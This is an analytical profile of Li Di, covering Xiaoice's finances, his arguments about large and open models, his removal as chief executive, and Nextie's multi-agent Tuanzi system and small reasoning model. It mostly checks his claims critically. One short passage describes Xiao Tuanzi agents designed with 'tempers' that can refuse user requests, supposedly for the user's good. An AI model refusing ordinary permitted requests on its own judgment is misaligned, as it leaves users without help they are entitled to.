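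These valuations were high relative to revenue. In August 2020 the company said its annual revenue was more than 100 million yuan. Sixth Tone reported the same sum as revenue "so far", and Xiaoice's director of business strategy gave it as the value of signed contracts. Even if it was annual revenue, the $700 million valuation was about 46 times that amount. The investor who supplied that valuation was hesitant about the business model. In 2021 the company planned to double its revenue, but neither Jia nor TMTPost gave a revenue figure with the 2022 round, so it's unclear whether it did.

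### Digital employees and "real demand"

In December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release, Li told a technology conference that digital employees were likely to be the first practical use of AI driven by real demand. *AI Digital Worker Probably to Change Life For Better* (Zou, 2022) reports his argument that companies had spent ten years moving their business online and could now reach huge numbers of people, but turned few of them into customers. Li said a virtual person who could befriend them would convert more, and cited Xiaoice Island's 39 percent retention rate as evidence.

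Retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, which Zou's report doesn't specify. Xiaoice Island was also an app for virtual friends, so its retention figure is little evidence of whether a bank needs a digital clerk. The word "first" was doubtful too, because businesses had paid for AI products such as search engines and recommendation algorithms, both of which Li mentioned in the same speech, long before 2022.

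Demand for digital workers grew. China Daily (2023) reported that Zhejiang province was encouraging online shops to use virtual hosts. The workplace app DingTalk had demonstrated an assistant that wrote job advertisements, screened applicants and booked interviews. But ChatGPT had already brought general chatbots a mass audience. *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (Lee, 2026), a discussion with the investor and AI executive Kai-Fu Lee, named 2026 as "Year Zero" for companies putting teams of AI agents to work. Lee sells such systems, so he has an interest in that date. Li seems to have been right that businesses would want AI workers, but wrong that these would come before general chatbots.

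### Model size and open-sourcing

By January 2024 more than 100 Chinese large language models were competing, and Li told TMTPost that he opposed both the race to build bigger ones and "blindly open-sourcing" them. Open-sourcing a model, in the industry's loose sense, means publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that others can download and adapt it. Li feared that cheap, inferior models would drive out good ones by starting a price war that left nobody earning enough to make better ones. He considered large models an expensive "basic capability" that was neither scarce nor especially hard to build. If so, their makers would have little except price to compete on. He expected the models to become "undifferentiated", and the competition to settle down, by the end of March.

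He had a commercial interest in this argument. A week earlier, his company had announced the official registration of its own large model. It would keep the model closed and planned to sell finished products instead of cheap access to it.

Li also listed what he saw as the mistakes of 2023. One was the assumption that more parameters always made a better model. He was right to doubt this, since training methods and data matter too. He said that expecting human-level AI to emerge quickly from larger models "goes against scientific laws", but he named no such law, and models have improved greatly since. He predicted that computing would stay expensive. Total spending has stayed high, but the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen steeply.

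Matters did not settle as soon as Li Di had predicted. That April, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was also dismissing open models as insignificant, according to *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024). Zhou Hongyi of the security firm 360 called claims that they were inferior "nonsense", and in June Caixin's *In Depth* (2024) described the question as one of the great debates in Chinese technology. Around the end of 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1, open models that stood out from the others. Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025) called their release a landmark, and its list of leading Chinese open models by then included Baidu's. In a 2025 interview with Bloomberg, Kai-Fu Lee expected the Chinese field to narrow to DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. That supports Li Di's view that many developers would drop out, but not his view that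 their models would be much the same.

Li's warning about inferior products has proved the least accurate. A Chinese journal article on open and closed models, *人工智能时代的开源与闭源技术模式探讨* (2025), describes start-ups and universities building on DeepSeek's models and Meta's Llama for work on legal documents, medical diagnosis and protein structures. It also cites a January 2025 piece in *Nature* on how DeepSeek's design and performance had astonished the world. Kai-Fu Lee thought DeepSeek's success gave open models an overwhelming advantage, though his own company was selling services built on them. Li's fear for developers' profits was better founded, since the article lists the difficulty of making money as a problem with open-sourcing.

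## The dispute over Xiaoice, his removal, and the founding of Nextie

In January 2024 Li told reporters that the race to build large models had gone wrong. He later said he had spent the previous year losing an argument inside his company about whether to train them at all. He told much of this story to 凤凰网 in September 2026. The account is one-sided, because no reply from Harry Shum or the Xiaoice Company has turned up, nor any company record of the change of chief executive. It is unclear who runs Xiaoice now.

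### The argument over large models

Li says the trouble began in late 2022, when the company shelved a proposal to buy processors for training larger models. ChatGPT came out that November, the same month Xiaoice announced it had raised a billion yuan.

In February 2023 his team released X-CoTA (小冰链, "Xiaoice chain"), a question-answering program that used chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before its answer. Testing began on 21 February, according to Pandaily's *Xiaoice's ChatGPT-Like App Starts Internal Testing*. Pandaily found that the program handled essay topics, news commentary and factual questions about as well as ChatGPT and gave up-to-date answers, but had trouble with complicated arithmetic and with context. Li says the company stopped X-CoTA a month later.

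X-CoTA had roughly 3.5 billion parameters, about 2% as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, according to 量子位's *仅4B大小可端侧部署！卡帕西预言的"认知模型"被国产做出来了* (2026), a promotional article from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI. It could look things up while it worked and decide what to do next. 凤凰网 compares it to DeepSeek's R1, which is too generous. Google researchers had described chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and R1's advance was in training a model to reason well. Li made much the same distinction in the interview, saying that chains of thought were unreliable because their steps were correlated without one causing the next, and that reasoning models needed training to fix this. Xiaoice lost an early start by stopping X-CoTA, but the model wasn't a finished rival to R1.

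Li says that in 2023 Shum barred him from training more large models in China, so he borrowed computing power from Microsoft and used it with the Japanese team instead. He says that by the end of the year the team had six of the top ten models in Japan on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and that its first-place model had beaten Meta's Llama. 量子位 reports that the Japanese model had 3.6 billion parameters and Llama had 65 billion.

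The result was probably less impressive than it sounds. Some Hugging Face rankings are based on test scores and others only on popularity, so "first place" is hard to interpret. The 65-billion-parameter Llama belonged to Meta's first version, which was trained mostly on English text and had been replaced that July. A small model trained for Japanese could well beat it in Japanese. Still, the result suggests that Li's engineers could train a competent model when they had the processors. Li says the company nevertheless refused to let him build a reasoning model.

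Li's statements at the time only partly fit this story. In January 2024 he told TMTPost that Xiaoice had been developing large-model technology since 2021 and would not create China's ChatGPT. The interview presented the company's refusal to join a "meaningless" contest over computing power as a matter of principle. Li now says some of that restraint was forced on him. He may have been discreet in 2024, since a chief executive can hardly tell the press that his chairman won't let him buy processors. But he also gave technical reasons for doubting the race, and he repeats several of them now that he can speak freely. Most likely he thought the race for size was a mistake but still wanted far more computing power than he got.

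The company had also just registered its own large model in China, which casts some doubt on the claim of a ban on training there, although it could have trained that model earlier or in Japan. Li was also less far-sighted about reasoning models in that interview than he now sounds. Asked about OpenAI's research, he said that many people were working in the direction of Q*, a rumoured reasoning project, but that "currently, it does not exist". OpenAI released its first reasoning model eight months later.

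There was also a financial case for caution. 凤凰网 reports that Xiaoice still had 100 million yuan in cash (about $14 million) while it was missing the boom in large models. That is a tenth of what the company said it had raised in November 2022. Li thought the money should have gone into models, but a chairman could have wanted to keep it to pay staff.

### How he lost the post

By 2024 the dispute was about control of the company. Li says he lost his job while he was investigating corruption inside Xiaoice, and he calls this absurd. The allegation rests on his word. He also claims that he lost his job because of the investigation, but the timing does not prove this. By his own account, he had been at odds with the people above him for more than a year, and that conflict could have led to his removal even without an investigation.

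Li blames his "blind spot" about who owned the company. 凤凰网 calls Shum the "actual controller" and a "major shareholder", but puts both terms in quotation marks. Several investment firms had bought into Xiaoice by then, and Microsoft had kept a small stake, so Shum's power could have come from his own shares, an agreement with other owners or his position as chairman. Any of these could have been enough to remove Li, who had no controlling stake.

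Li told 凤凰网 that he once felt he had thrown Xiaoice away. He no longer feels that way, he said, because Xiaoice "isn't a human daughter" and its form doesn't matter. In his view, whatever he is working on is called Xiaoice, though the brand legally belongs to the company he left.

### Starting again

Li founded Nextie on 9 December 2025. Later that month he made a surprise presentation of the company at a pitch event where he had been expected to appear as a mentor. The event was run by MiraclePlus, the start-up investor and incubator of Qi Lu, a former senior Microsoft executive who had overseen Bing. Li told 凤凰网 that Lu had advised him to do what he wanted without guessing what others hoped for, and to stay kind.

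Li brought in people who knew Xiaoice's technology. 量子位 names Zeng Min (曾敏), a Xiaoice co-founder who had overseen the design of its open-ended conversation system, and Wang Wenlan (王文斓), who had led its work on large models and algorithms. The article also calls Li a former executive deputy head of Microsoft's Asian engineering institute, a slightly more senior-sounding version of his 2018 title.

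In April 2026 Nextie announced that Atypical Ventures and Kai-Fu Lee's Sinovation Ventures had jointly led its first, "angel" round, and that MiraclePlus and the investor David Ku had also invested. Nextie had completed two funding rounds within about four months of its founding, and told 量子位 that it had enough money for three to five years. Lee, whose firm now has a stake in Nextie, has predicted that 2026 would be "Year Zero" for teams of AI agents.

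When 凤凰网 visited Nextie, seven people were working in MiraclePlus's shared office. *明日新程创始人李笛：不到20人的团队配了76个AI 员工，一人公司不再是概念* (佟, 张 and colleagues, 2026) reported that the company had fewer than 20 staff and 76 AI agents by October. In it, Li said a small team's main advantage was that it could adapt quickly when conditions changed. He also thought AI would lengthen careers, because people would no longer lose physical stamina just as they gained experience. He expected the "one-person company" to change how people work.

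That may happen, but Nextie is weak evidence for it. It employs several people for every job that a one-person company would leave to its owner, and it relied on investors' money. The count of 76 agents also doesn't show how much useful work they do. Li himself says of agents that "a group isn't a quantity, a group is rules", and that adding more of them can just create more hindrance.

### How the agents reach an answer

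Nextie's main product is Tuanzi (团子, "dumpling"), a multi-agent system in which several AI programs work on a request together. Xiao Tuanzi (小团子), which Nextie opened to test users on 17 September, has a more personal style. Its agents have tempers and can refuse requests, compete with one another and vote an agent out, supposedly all for the user's good. 凤凰网 likens the setting to Xiaoice Island, the earlier app for virtual friends.

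In Nextie's design, the agents debate a problem, vote, and pass only the agreed result to the next stage. Voting can improve an answer if the agents make different mistakes. If each of five agents is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is still right only 70% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 32% of the time, less often than any single agent.

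Agents built from the same model are likely to share mistakes, a problem Li says he is trying to solve. He told 凤凰网 that general models give balanced, comprehensive answers and are too easily persuaded, agreeing first with one argument and then with its opposite. People are useful to one another partly because they can cover each other's blind spots. An instruction such as "you are a cautious investor" can give an agent a distinct outlook, but the effect wears off as new text comes in. Li compares the agent to an inexperienced actor who walks on stage as a guerrilla captain and forgets the part two minutes later. His system therefore has to keep reminding each agent of its role until the task is finished.

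The team looked for rules of debate in academic papers published between 1800 and 2020. 量子位 reports that it studied how people reach better decisions by arguing, reflecting, challenging one another and voting, and then chose five measures of a good group decision:

- It considers enough points of view.
- It meets needs the user has not stated.
- It weighs opposing arguments in depth.
- Someone can act on it.
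- The group can explain it.

These measures seem sensible for questions with no known correct answer, such as which career to choose or how to plan a business. But without one, the voting arithmetic doesn't fully apply, and a judge has to decide how well an answer does on each measure.

Passing on only the agreed result could save a lot of computing. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing power to process. In a six-stage task where five agents each write 2,000 tokens per stage, the agents would read 750,000 tokens of old discussion in total if each one reread all the earlier debates. They would read only 37,500 if a 500-token conclusion replaced each debate. Either way, they would write 60,000 tokens and also have to read one another's remarks during each debate.

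Nextie reports a saving of over 50%. That is plausible compared with a system whose agents share everything, but would be much less plausible compared with one model working alone, which would write only 12,000 tokens in this example. The shortcut also removes any objection that loses the vote from the later discussion, even if the objection was right.

### The model that is supposed to forget

The other part of the plan is what Li calls a cognitive model, a small model that keeps ways of thinking but drops factual knowledge. Nextie released its first, 新程Alpha, by June 2026. Its 4 billion parameters take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes each, a common format, which is small enough for a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 gigabytes in the same format. Li wants robots and personal devices to run the model themselves, so that an agent could act on its own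 initiative all day for the price of some electricity, without renting computing power.

Li uses Go to explain the idea. A model trained on enough Go games develops a way of thinking about Go, but the thinking remains tied to the game. If someone could separate that thinking from the game, the same strategic sense might help in a business contest. He credits Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, with the same prediction. Karpathy had suggested that about a billion parameters could be enough for a "cognitive core" that lacks a vast store of facts.

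According to 量子位, Nextie built its model by applying reinforcement learning to an existing open reasoning model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better-scoring ones. Li told 凤凰网 that the result is an enhanced reasoning model rather than a new kind, so the article's description of it as the industry's first cognitive model is mostly a matter of naming. Using an open model also meant that Li was building on openly published weights in 2026, after opposing "blindly open-sourcing" them in 2024.

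It is harder to tell whether the model has separated thinking from knowledge. Reinforcement learning doesn't delete facts by itself, and a small model stores fewer facts than a large one simply because it is small. A convincing test would train the model on one subject and show that its reasoning improved in another it hadn't been trained on. The Go analogy doesn't settle the question, because Go champions are not usually champions at poker or business. Large models miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" largely because they receive words as chunks, called tokens, instead of letters. Removing facts wouldn't fix that, although 量子位 also cites the mistake as a sign that knowledge isn't intelligence.

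Even Nextie's own descriptions of its models differ. In June, 量子位 wrote that the 4-billion-parameter model could apply a way of thinking from one field to an unrelated one. In September, Li described his 4-billion-parameter models as very specific and close to the thinking of a particular person or group, and said an 8-billion-parameter model, still in training, would generalise better. One of the smaller models, Xiao Di (小笛), is named after him, and he says it can completely represent him in a discussion among agents. He trains such models on small amounts of data and avoids putting examples in their instructions because models copy examples too closely.

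The boldest claim is that 新程Alpha matches GPT-5.4, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The claim covers only group decision tasks, scored on the five measures that Nextie devised. The result may be real, because a small model can do well on a narrow task it was trained for, but it would not make the two models equal in general.

### Scaling, costs and companionship

Li's case for small models rests on his view of where AI is going. He told 凤凰网 that large models were only the "appetiser" for collective intelligence, and that the important progress ran from chain of thought to reasoning to cognition. He did not consider image and video generation a real upheaval. He also thought that no company could keep a technical lead for long, because others would catch up.

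Scaling means improving models by using more parameters, data and computing. Researchers usually measure the result by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A common formula is *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ, where *C* is the amount of computing, *L*₀ is a floor the loss cannot go below, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much computing removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. Each further equal improvement takes more computing, which is the best argument for Li's position.

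But the formula doesn't show that large models are obsolete. A small fall in loss can come with a large gain in ability, and better data and training methods can lower the loss without more computing. Nextie also built its own model from another developer's, which had already learned language and much of its reasoning, so Li's team still depends on the stage of development he calls the appetiser.

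Li makes a stronger case about how to measure an AI business. He calls daily active users and annual recurring revenue "worthless" and would use the ratio of computing cost to revenue instead. The older measures suited email and similar software, where one more user costs almost nothing, but an AI company pays for computing every time it answers. If it earns 10 yuan a month from each customer and spends 12 on computing, the ratio is 1.2, and doubling the number of customers doubles the loss. Li would also charge according to the value of the result, so a business decision would cost more than a casual chat.

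The ratio leaves out salaries, marketing and much else. The computing needed for a given level of performance has also become much cheaper, so a company with a poor ratio today may be building an audience that it can serve profitably next year. The ratio also makes a company with Li's plans look better than it is. When a model runs on the customer's laptop, the customer pays for the electricity and the seller's computing cost is close to zero, even if few people want the product. The ratio is a good check on whether a popular service can survive, but it can't replace counting users.

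He doesn't think greater ability necessarily brings in more money, either. He says the steppe wolf is strong but extinct (it is not in fact extinct), while the husky is weak and silly but lives well on what it can coax from people. He considers the husky's talent more advanced because it brings the animal closer to humans.

Li now calls AI socialising a "false proposition" and says that emotional companionship was never a separate line of business. He argues that emotional skill should go into everything an AI does, and that using it to build a virtual boyfriend as a companion underuses it. Yet as late as January 2024 he told TMTPost that Xiaoice had always aimed to create a partner with a long-term emotional bond to people, which he considered more valuable in the long run than a useful AI product. His company had also let customers design virtual boyfriends and girlfriends.

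The XiaoIce paper partly supports both versions. Li and his co-authors gave the chatbot hundreds of practical skills alongside its emotional ones, which is close to what he recommends now. But their stated aim was to build a companion with lasting emotional ties to users, and they measured success by the length of conversations, whether or not users got anything done.

Li has a good reason for changing his mind, since most of Xiaoice's revenue came from businesses even when millions of people were talking to it. But many of those people plainly wanted companionship for its own sake, and some felt betrayed when the company altered their virtual partners. Li has kept part of the idea. According to 凤凰网, he wants Nextie's network of people and agents to have enough emotional value that users will pay for it.
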